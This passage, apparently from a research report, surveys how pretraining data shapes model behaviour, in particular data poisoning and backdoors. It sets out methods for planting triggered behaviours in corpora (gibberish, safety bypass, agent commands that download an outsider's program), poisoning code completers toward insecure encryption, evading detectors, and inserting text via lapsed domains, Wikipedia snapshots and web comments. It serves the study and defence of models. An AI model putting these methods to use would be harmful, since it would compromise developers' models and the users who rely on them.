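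The researchers hypothesise that toxicity is easier to suppress in a model that has seen more of it. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts must share dimensions. In the researchers' toy model, rarely seen patterns overlapped most with others. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, pushing a model away from it may therefore damage unrelated abilities. More toxic text should give the concept a more distinct representation.

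To test this, they compared four ways of making the finished models less toxic: a written instruction, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

| Method of correction | Toxicity score with no 4chan text | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
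| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The model pretrained with 4chan text was initially more toxic than the clean model, but each method left it less toxic. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after preference tuning and steering. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering hardly affected its predictions and still left it less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering.

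The benefit generally peaked at 10 to 15% 4chan text, though the researchers warn that the best amount will vary between models. Anyone who used the base model without correcting it would get more abusive output, which is a drawback for an open-weight release. Software produced all the toxicity scores, so the results also depend on what it classifies as toxic.

### What would settle the dispute

The arguments for filtering and for keeping toxic text may both be right about different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. They suggest it works less well for propensities, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on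 broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data filtered to remove every image judged unsafe. The models still produced unsafe images, at a rate of 23.1% when the training data was real photographs. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate for every model tested, including those trained on the cleanest data.

Minder and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison for text. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens, with identical post-training. One model learned from all the documents. For another, they masked the loss on every harmful document. Others learned from the harmful text with short inserted comments that judged it by a written set of values. All the models trained with comments resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than either the filtered or the unfiltered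 model. This favours explaining harmful text over deleting it, but does not show that uncommented toxic text helps.

Their results also conflict with those of Maini and colleagues on how long the benefits last. After further training on chemistry lessons, every model became much easier to misuse, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry samples prevented this. The models that had seen comments from the start of pretraining still kept their advantage in following the written values.

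A decisive experiment would vary the amount of toxic text while holding everything else fixed, including the total number of tokens and the post-training. It would need several mixtures between 0% and 5% toxic text, a range in which Li and colleagues trained no models, because few developers would consider using a corpus that was one-tenth 4chan posts. The researchers would measure toxicity after post-training and again after the kind of harmless fine-tuning a customer might do. If the models trained on toxic text were less toxic than the others at both points, developers would have a good reason to keep some of it. If this advantage disappeared after the fine-tuning, removing the toxic text would be the safer choice for open-weight models.

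To test the distinction between knowledge and propensities, researchers could filter one corpus for both and apply the same fine-tuning to the resulting model. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the missing knowledge would stay missing while the abusive behaviour returned. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments on pretraining data are slow to produce results and can be expensive and error-prone.

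Insecure code involves both knowledge and propensity. A model must know an outdated encryption method to write a call to it, but preferring that method to a modern one is a propensity. If the developer had removed every example of the old method, the payments company's tool might never suggest it, but might also fail to recognise it in the company's older files.

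## Insecure code suggestions and the study by Schuster and colleagues

The payments company cannot show that pretraining data caused its tool's outdated encryption, because it has no second model trained without that data. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) compares code completion models trained on public code with and without insecure files that the researchers had added.

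Older code completers used information such as a variable's type to work out the possible ways to continue a line, and could produce a very long list. Newer ones use a language model to pick a short list of the most likely continuations.

### Two completers and three bad suggestions

The researchers tested two code completers, one with the design of GPT-2 and the other called Pythia. Microsoft's Visual Studio used Pythia, which is unrelated to the later language models of the same name. This Pythia is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It takes in code as a tree of program elements and predicts only attributes, such as the name of a setting in an encryption module.

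The researchers took 3,400 of the most popular Python repositories from a 2020 archive of GitHub. They trained both completers on 2,800 of them and kept the rest for tuning and testing. GPT-2 started with some numerical representations of words from OpenAI's English model but learned everything else from this code. Training took 12 to 15 hours on one graphics card, so both models were very small by current standards. The programmer's actual choice was among the top five suggestions 92.7% of the time for GPT-2 and 88.5% for Pythia.

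The first insecure suggestion was ECB mode. The standard AES cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a longer message needs a rule, called a mode, for handling successive blocks. ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks look the same after encryption. If the payments company encrypted its transaction records this way, a thief without the key could see which blocks repeated. A mode such as CBC hides these repeats by mixing each block with the previous encrypted block.

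The second suggestion was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an attacker who intercepts the connection steal login details. Python's name for it, PROTOCOL_SSLv3, is easy to confuse with PROTOCOL_SSLv23, which despite its name selects newer and safer protocols.

The third concerned encryption keys made from passwords. Software runs the password through a hash function many times, which slows down anyone trying to guess it. The researchers cited a recommended minimum of 1,000 rounds and tested whether GPT-2 would suggest far fewer. They could not run this test on Pythia because it doesn't predict numbers.

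### Poisoning a corpus or a finished model

In data poisoning, the attacker can only add files to repositories that the developer will use for training. In model poisoning, the attacker changes a finished model by training it further on bad examples. This requires access to the model, which someone at a company that makes editor plugins or rents out servers might have. Either way, the attacker never touches the code of the programmer who later receives the suggestion.

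To measure the effect on code in general, the researchers inserted a line calling for the relevant choice into 1,500 files the models had not seen. The table shows how often the insecure option was the top suggestion.

| Completer and insecure option | Clean model | Poisoned corpus | Poisoned finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
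| GPT-2, too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Pythia, ECB mode | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.7% |

Poisoning the corpus did not reduce general accuracy. The poisoned versions of GPT-2 had the right answer in their top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, about the same as the clean model, so a developer who checked only this score would not have noticed the poisoning. A narrower test might have raised suspicion, because the models became worse at predicting other settings in the same modules. Their first suggestion was right 50% of the time for AES, down from 60%, and 29% for SSL, down from 41%.

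Pythia's results show that the same bad files can affect two models very differently. After corpus poisoning, ECB never became Pythia's top suggestion, but it appeared in the top five in 91.8% of files, up from 72.8%.

The researchers also tried to limit the attack to one project's code. After they poisoned an already trained GPT-2 model to do this, ECB was the top suggestion in 73.6% of the target's files and 0.3% of other files. The model's average confidence in ECB in those other files fell from 7.7% to 0.3%, so an auditor who tested it on any other code would have found it safer than the clean model. Corpus poisoning was harder to confine to the target. It made ECB the top suggestion in 49.5% of the target's files and 22.0% of other files.

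### Finding the bad files

Schuster and colleagues tested two ways of finding poisoned files in a training corpus. Both examine the model's internal representation of each file. Activation clustering sorts the files into two groups and labels one of them poisoned. Spectral signatures score each file by how far its representation lies from the average along the direction in which the representations vary most. The researchers gave both methods a large advantage by supplying examples of the planted files.

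Both methods still did badly. Activation clustering wrongly flagged between 34% and 88% of clean files, depending on the model and the attack, and spectral signatures wrongly flagged between 18% and 90%. In the attack meant to make GPT-2 suggest ECB, activation clustering flagged 86% of the planted files but also 81% of the clean ones, which is little better than flagging files at random. Spectral signatures did much better in the attack meant to make Pythia suggest SSLv3, where they found 98% of the planted files and wrongly flagged 20.5% of the clean ones.

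Repository size was also a poor guide to poisoning. The attack added at least 800 files, with about 180,000 lines of code on average. Only 1.5% of repositories were that big, but they supplied about 42% of the lines in the corpus, so a developer could hardly discard them all. A defender who already suspected ECB could instead search for files that mentioned it unusually often.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that researchers had often used spectral signatures with poor settings. In two thirds of their test scenarios, better settings than the usual ones reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 42 percentage points. In one case, the rate fell from 100% to 4.29%. However, their method discards 10% or 15% of the training data, and most of the discarded data is clean if the attacker planted only 1% of the training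 set.

They also found that the share of planted files a method catches poorly predicts whether a model retrained without the flagged files still misbehaves. Schuster and colleagues measured only how many files each method flagged, so they may have underestimated how well detection could work.

### Cleaning the model

A third defence, fine-pruning, works on the finished model. The researchers removed the least active 80% of units in GPT-2's last layer, then fine-tuned the model on clean code to repair the damage. They treated Pythia similarly.

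Fine-pruning worked very well on GPT-2. After corpus poisoning, it cut the share of test files in which ECB was the top suggestion from 100% to 0%, and the share for SSLv3 from 90.5% to 0.1%. The model's average confidence in ECB fell to 0.2%, below the clean model's 7.8%. More of the poisoning's effect remained in Pythia. After untargeted corpus poisoning, fine-pruning cut the share for SSLv3 from 39.5% to 7.3%, but in the files of targeted projects SSLv3 was still the top suggestion a third of the time, down from 96.7%.

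The defence reduced general accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia. The researchers considered this a serious loss for a code completer, and it was larger than the loss from the poisoning itself. A company that knew its model was insecure might accept the lower accuracy, but few would accept it as a precaution.

### What the study shows about inheritance

The study is strong evidence that pretraining data shape a model's behaviour, which is the first premise of the argument about withheld data. The researchers knew which files they had added, and the model's suggestions changed dramatically when they trained it on those files.

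The study does not directly test the second premise, that such effects survive fine-tuning. The bad files were in the completer's main training corpus, and the poisoned completer was not fine-tuned afterwards, unlike the model the payments company downloaded.

Two parts of the study come closer to testing inheritance. One is the set of model-poisoning tests, in which one party trained a clean model and another fine-tuned it on bad examples. These tests show that a small amount of later training can override what a model learned earlier, and that anyone who downloads the altered model receives the bad behaviour. To test inheritance, the bad examples would have to be in the original training data, with clean fine-tuning afterwards.

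The fine-pruning test used the relevant order, bad data first and clean data second, and most of the effect disappeared. But the researchers combined fine-tuning with removing units, so the result does not show what clean fine-tuning would have done alone. They also used clean code from the same kind of public repositories as the original corpus. A company's own code might contain very few encryption choices and so do less to correct the model.

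Bommasani and colleagues cited the study to illustrate data poisoning, shortly after warning that one poisoned foundation model might affect every application built on it. The study supports their point about data poisoning, but not their warning about applications. They also wrote that the attack needed "only a few malicious files", but it used at least 800, which is few only relative to the whole corpus.

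### Later studies of poisoned code models

In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, in two code models during pretraining. The backdoors still worked after the models were fine-tuned on clean data for five tasks, including finding defects and translating between programming languages.

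This shows that a behaviour planted in pretraining can survive fine-tuning for a different task, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker was assumed to train and publish the whole model, so the researchers could change the training method as well as the data. Someone who can only add files to GitHub has much less control. The researchers also used triggers that would seldom occur in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning had little chance to overwrite the planted behaviour. An ordinary bad habit isn't protected in this way, so fine-tuning might correct the model if the payments company's own code used modern encryption often enough.

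Attackers can also add bad examples after a model's release. Some companies keep training their code completion models on users' reactions to suggestions, and Sun, Du and colleagues found in *FDI* (2024) that any user can supply misleading reactions. A search of the original pretraining corpus would not find these examples.

Planted code has also become harder to recognise. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that early attacks used insecure patterns that a code scanner could spot. Later attacks used language models to rewrite the code so that it kept the flaw but got past scanners, other language models and human reviewers. This weakens the fourth premise, because an outsider who searched the corpus with those methods could miss the planted files.

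Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, a tool that looks for poisoning without access to the corpus or the model's weights. The auditor names a type of vulnerability and supplies unfinished but harmless code in which it could occur. CodeScan adds many different next tokens to this code, collects the model's completions, and looks for a recurring structure. It then uses a language model to check whether that structure contains the vulnerability.

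CodeScan examines the structure of code because poisoned completions can differ in variable and file names, while innocent code is often repetitive. An earlier scanner that searched for identical wording wrongly flagged many clean models. In a test on 117 models, covering four kinds of attack and three vulnerabilities, CodeScan identified poisoned models with over 97% accuracy.

So an outsider can sometimes find planted behaviour without the training data, contrary to the strongest version of the third premise. But the auditor must already be looking for the right vulnerability. The attacks in this test used fine-tuning data, so the results do not show whether CodeScan would find a pretraining flaw after a customer had fine-tuned the model again.

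### Insecure code with no attacker

The clean completers already suggested insecure options. Before the researchers added any files, ECB was among GPT-2's top five suggestions in every test file, and SSLv3 was among them in 91%. The researchers picked three real programs from GitHub for their case studies, and an anonymous reviewer noticed that two of them already misused encryption in other ways.

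OpenAI noticed similar behaviour in Codex, its early family of code models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) suggested that Codex could pick up "bad habits" from untrusted code. When asked to set up two common kinds of encryption, Codex models of various sizes often used clearly insecure settings. It was unclear whether larger models did better.

Public code corpora contain many known flaws. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) audited The Stack v2, a public corpus of almost 600 million code files. They searched an archive of nearly all public version histories for later changes to these files in any project. Newer versions existed for 17% of the files, and 17% of these were bug fixes. About 3% of the corpus was therefore code that somebody had already corrected. Even a smaller, filtered and deduplicated version contained files affected by 6,947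 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

These counts are approximate, because the researchers identified fixes from keywords in programmers' notes. The method also misses flaws that nobody has fixed, and 58% of the files had never been modified. *The Stack* (2022) had warned that the first version was not fully scanned for malware.

With the version histories, a developer could replace a flawed file with its corrected version instead of deleting it. The payments company's supplier could then keep encryption examples in its corpus while correcting some of the flawed ones.

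The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) concludes that pretraining data are the root cause of insecure output, because insecure patterns are common in public repositories. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from models retrained without ordinary insecure code.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tried such a comparison on a small scale. They ran a security scanner on 113,811 Python functions from GitHub, and it flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%. They then trained one model on all the functions and another on only those that passed. When asked to look up a user in a database, the first model wrote a query that an attacker could hijack, and the second attempted a safe one. But this was one of only five requests, and the models' answers to most of the others were too broken to judge for security. When asked to encrypt some text,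 neither model wrote any encryption. Both models also started from CodeT5, an existing pretrained code model, so the filter did not change the original pretraining data.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traced a single flaw that is common on GitHub and lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to share. Popular chatbots reproduced the flaw in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when asked for secure code. This is consistent with the models having learned the pattern from GitHub, but they might also have produced it because it is the simplest solution, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

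### How often newer models write insecure code

An early study found that about 40% of programs written by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were vulnerable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as background to a much larger test, which checked whether 380,800 programs from 32 models worked and whether they withstood an attack. The prompts used to generate the programs did not mention security.

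Other recent counts use different methods. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models. Veracode, which sells security testing, tested 11 new models on 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's count of files that they attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share insecure |
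|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Programs that worked but failed a security test, for the newest main model in each family | 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Veracode | Failures on security tasks | 32% for the best model (GPT-5.5), about half for the worst |
| *Broken by Default* | Vulnerable answers to the 500 prompts | 48.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 62.4% (GPT-4o) |
| *Securing AI-Generated Code* | Files with at least one detectable weakness, out of 7,703 | 12.1% |

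These rates are not directly comparable, because security benchmarks consist mostly of tasks where a mistake is likely, while many files on GitHub involve no security decision. Programmers may also have corrected some of the GitHub files before publishing them.

Sources differ on whether newer models write more secure code. *AI writes half our code now* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Veracode's average pass rate was 56% across more than 100 models, almost unchanged from 55% when its testing began. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest main model in each of seven families wrote more code that was both working and secure than the earliest one they tested. For OpenAI, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had been about 10% with GPT-5. None of the 32 models they tested is as recent as GPT-6 Astra.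 The two findings may both be right, because an average over a changing set of models can stay flat while individual families improve.

Two flaws remained in code from nearly every model. In one, the program copies a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. In the other, the program fails to remove line breaks from the headers of a web response. The researchers call this a blind spot shared by the whole field. Overlapping training data could explain why models from independent developers share these flaws, though the study did not examine any corpus.

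Other results point to causes outside the training data. When a task involved checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm. On tasks that involved loading stored data, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. None of the JavaScript programs were insecure on these tasks, because their loader was safe by default.

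The payments company could use this tendency without knowing anything about the pretraining corpus. If it put a function for modern encryption in the files its tool reads, the tool would be more likely to suggest that function.

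## Planted text and whether later training removes it

The argument about withheld data depends on some effects of pretraining data surviving later training. Researchers can isolate such effects by planting text in a model's training data and comparing the model with a matching one trained without that text. Schuster and colleagues planted text in a code completer's training data but did not adapt the model to a new use. Later groups pretrained language models on planted text, then turned them into chatbots or agents using clean data.

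### Four planted behaviours

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text, scattered at random, made up 0.1% of these tokens, or 100 million. They then used supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to make the models helpful and safe. They counted a behaviour as persistent if it still differed measurably from that of an unpoisoned model after this tuning.

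| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact, over another | No | Persisted |

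Models poisoned to bypass their safety training often gave incoherent answers to harmful requests when the trigger was present, while clean models did not. The paper suggests that the poisoned models were too weak to learn the full bypass. The models were trained on only about 5% of the available corpus, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for a fully trained model of the same design.

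The planted preferences are the closest match to the payments company's problem, because they need no trigger and can affect any user who asks about the subject. The researchers planted 50 product preferences, such as one printer brand over another, and 50 false factual comparisons. After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers on questions they had not seen. But the test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it could detect a bias too small to change what the model would write.

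The researchers also tried smaller amounts of planted text for the gibberish behaviour. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% of the corpus as at 0.1%, and the behaviour still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than the clean ones, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

### A count or a percentage

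All the models in that study trained on the same amount of text, so the results could not show whether the share of planted text or the number of planted documents mattered. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

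The team trained each size of model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus and repeated every combination three times. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

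The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the planted share:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If an attack needed a fixed percentage of the corpus, an attacker would have to plant ten times as much text in a corpus ten times as large. If it needs a fixed number of documents, the extra clean text gives no protection, and a larger corpus also offers more places to put the planted documents. The table compares the number of documents that worked with a hypothetical attack that needs 0.001% of the corpus.

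| Corpus size | Documents needed at 0.001% | 250 documents as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 71 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 1,548 | 0.00016% |
| 5.93 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | About 35,000 | 0.000007% |

The percentage rule would have underestimated the number of documents needed in the smallest corpus, predicting success with 71 when 100 failed. In the 260-billion-token corpus, it would have overestimated the number, giving six times as many as were enough. The last row is an extrapolation, since the team trained no model on trillions of tokens.

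Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text.

Filtering helps more than dilution if an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data. A filter that caught 99% of planted documents would leave two or three out of 250, and an attacker would need to plant about 25,000 for 250 to get through. But such a filter is hard to build when nobody knows what the planted documents look like.

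### Where the count does not hold

Anthropic's summary of the study limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Other behaviours can need many more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant hidden actions in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 examples, even when the data was 49% planted examples.

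A percentage is still the better measure of damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The results roughly fit a power law:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share of the tokens, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the corrupted share multiplies Δ by 2ᵃ. The researchers prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a would generally be 2, so doubling the share would quadruple Δ. The values of a they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

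An attacker who wants to make a whole model worse has to corrupt more text as the corpus grows. A backdoor changes the response to one rare input, and the rest of the corpus contains almost no text that would teach the model a different response.

### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues also found evidence that clean training can weaken planted behaviour. They took a partly trained Pythia language model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the planted text.

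In a related test, the model at first sometimes switched language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor, but it also quickly stopped most of these false activations, so a tester would have been less likely to discover the backdoor by chance.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After the team trained the poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples in which an assistant answered German questions in English, the share of triggered responses in German fell almost to zero. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model in which they had planted the same behaviour through fine-tuning. After 100 corrective examples, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time.

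Those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a developer could use them only after guessing what that behaviour was. But ordinary clean data also worked in one test. The team fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then continued training it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the backdoor had almost disappeared.

These results may be compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the two groups planted different behaviours and trained the models differently afterwards. Ordinary post-training data does little to train a model to ignore a trigger for gibberish. Safety training repeatedly trains it to refuse harmful requests, and training it to answer German questions in English directly counters a planted switch to German. Planted behaviour may therefore last longest when no later training addresses it.

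Zhang and colleagues planted 100 million tokens in their main experiments, about 240 times as many as were in the 250 documents used in the later study by Souly and colleagues. Even the smallest clearly successful attack by Zhang and colleagues used more than twice as many tokens as those 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of their 72 gibberish models, so their results show that 250 documents can plant a behaviour during pretraining, but not that the behaviour would survive post-training.

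### Agents and larger models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted action could survive the longer training of an agent. The action was to write a command that would download and run an outsider's program. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands.

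The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. They ran each test prompt 32 times and recorded how often the model wrote the planted command.

| Parameters | Company name: at least once in 32 attempts | Company name: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
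|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages of three training runs, which varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company-name trigger, the result over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Later training made the behaviour easier to trigger. Just after pretraining, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for 30.2% of prompts containing the company name. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so for 92.0%, because it had learned the conversation format used in the test. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning hardly changed that rate.

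The form of the planted text also mattered. The table covers documents that described the behaviour as a fact in ordinary prose. When the documents showed it in sample conversations, the largest model's figure was 3.2% rather than 92.7%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of response but not a learned "fact". A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the prose documents, whose effect is more durable.

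Tests without the trigger showed almost no sign of the poisoning. The poisoned agents never wrote the planted command during an ordinary test of their skills, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tasks. Their general abilities closely matched those of unpoisoned models.

This behaviour needed far more planted text than gibberish did. With 250 documents, it appeared in none of the five models tested. With 2,500, the highest rate was 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents alone did not predict how often the behaviour appeared. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. The researchers trained only one model for each of these lower amounts, so chance could explain much of the difference.

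In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from the largest model than from the smallest. They planted preferences between companies such as Boeing and Airbus in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the tokens planted, the smallest model chose the favoured company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest 19.0 points more often. After clean fine-tuning, these differences fell to 7.4 and 2.6 points respectively.

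The test used only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points may mean little. Zhang and colleagues found lasting preferences in models several times larger, so size alone cannot explain why the preferences faded here. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, which may partly explain the difference.

These models are all much smaller than leading ones. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested none above 4 billion parameters. They also left out midtraining.

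### Getting planted text into a corpus

All these researchers added the text to the corpus themselves. An outside attacker would have to get it there through public websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this.

The first affects image datasets made up of web links, such as LAION's. The content behind a link can change after the dataset's release, and when a website's owner stops paying for its address, anyone can buy it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in the dataset LAION-400M. They bought several lapsed addresses and counted the requests for images but supplied none. During the study they recorded more than 800 downloads of datasets that an attacker could have altered.

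The other route is Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers often reverse malicious edits within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in it permanently. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate from this research that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's tokens in this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus for the first OLMo models, so the altered tokens would be about 0.27% of that corpus. Newer corpora may be less exposed, because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

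Carlini and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the datasets' maintainers and proposed defences. A maintainer can publish a hash of each image, so that people who download it can check whether it has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. But the checks also discard images that someone has merely resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking snapshots in random order or waiting for volunteers to correct recent edits.

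Graf and colleagues studied a route through far more websites: public comments. They estimated the chance that text aimed at a random page in Common Crawl would reach a finished corpus, by multiplying three measured rates:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The three numbers are, in order, the share of pages with comments, the share of planted comments that remained after software extracted the main text from the page, and the share of the resulting pages that passed the filters used for Dolma 3. At this rate, getting 250 planted comments into the corpus would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which software could do automatically.

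The estimate has two weaknesses. The researchers replaced comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting on real websites, many of which may block automated comments. The planted comments also averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the 1,680-token documents in the study where 250 documents were enough, so an attacker might need many more than 250 comments.

Developers could remove comments, filter them separately or compare snapshots of a page to find recently added text. The makers of Soofi S's training data rewrote some web pages with a language model, which offers partial protection. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about companies.

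### Looking for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used lapsed web addresses to plant material in two image datasets. They looked for addresses that had changed hands and now supplied different images. In one dataset, one address fitted this pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In the other, LAION-400M, they found no malicious case, although about 183 million images had changed at least slightly within nine months of the dataset's release.

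The search covered only one method of attack and could not rule out planted comments or edits.

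## Biases and dispositions that fine-tuning leaves in place

If the payments company's tool picked up outdated encryption in pretraining, it most likely learned it from ordinary code that nobody wrote to influence a model. Most of the stereotypes and habits in a corpus also come from material written for other purposes. Backdoors can survive post-training, but attackers choose them partly for that reason. The effects of ordinary text and code are harder to study because later training data often contain the same stereotypes or habits.

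### Separating the two sources

Suppose a base model associates surgeons with men, and so does the version that someone has fine-tuned to sort job applications. The association may have survived fine-tuning, or the applications may have taught it afresh. To tell these apart, researchers can pretrain two models on different text and then fine-tune both in exactly the same way. If B(P, F) is the rate of some behaviour after pretraining on P and fine-tuning on F, the inherited effect is:

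B(P₁, F) − B(P₀, F)

Comparing this with the difference before fine-tuning shows how much of the effect survived.

Pretraining several models is expensive, so some researchers instead take two existing base models and fine-tune a copy of each on each of two datasets. By comparing the four resulting models, they can see whether a behaviour follows the base model or the fine-tuning data. Because existing base models usually differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, this method can trace a behaviour to a base model but not to its corpus.

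### The dispute over social bias

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced political slant from pretraining data to fine-tuned classifiers. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, on left-leaning or right-leaning text. They took this text from either news sites or Reddit and removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. They then fine-tuned every version on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation.

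Extra pretraining text changed the models' responses to 62 political statements, though usually not by much. In the clearest case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

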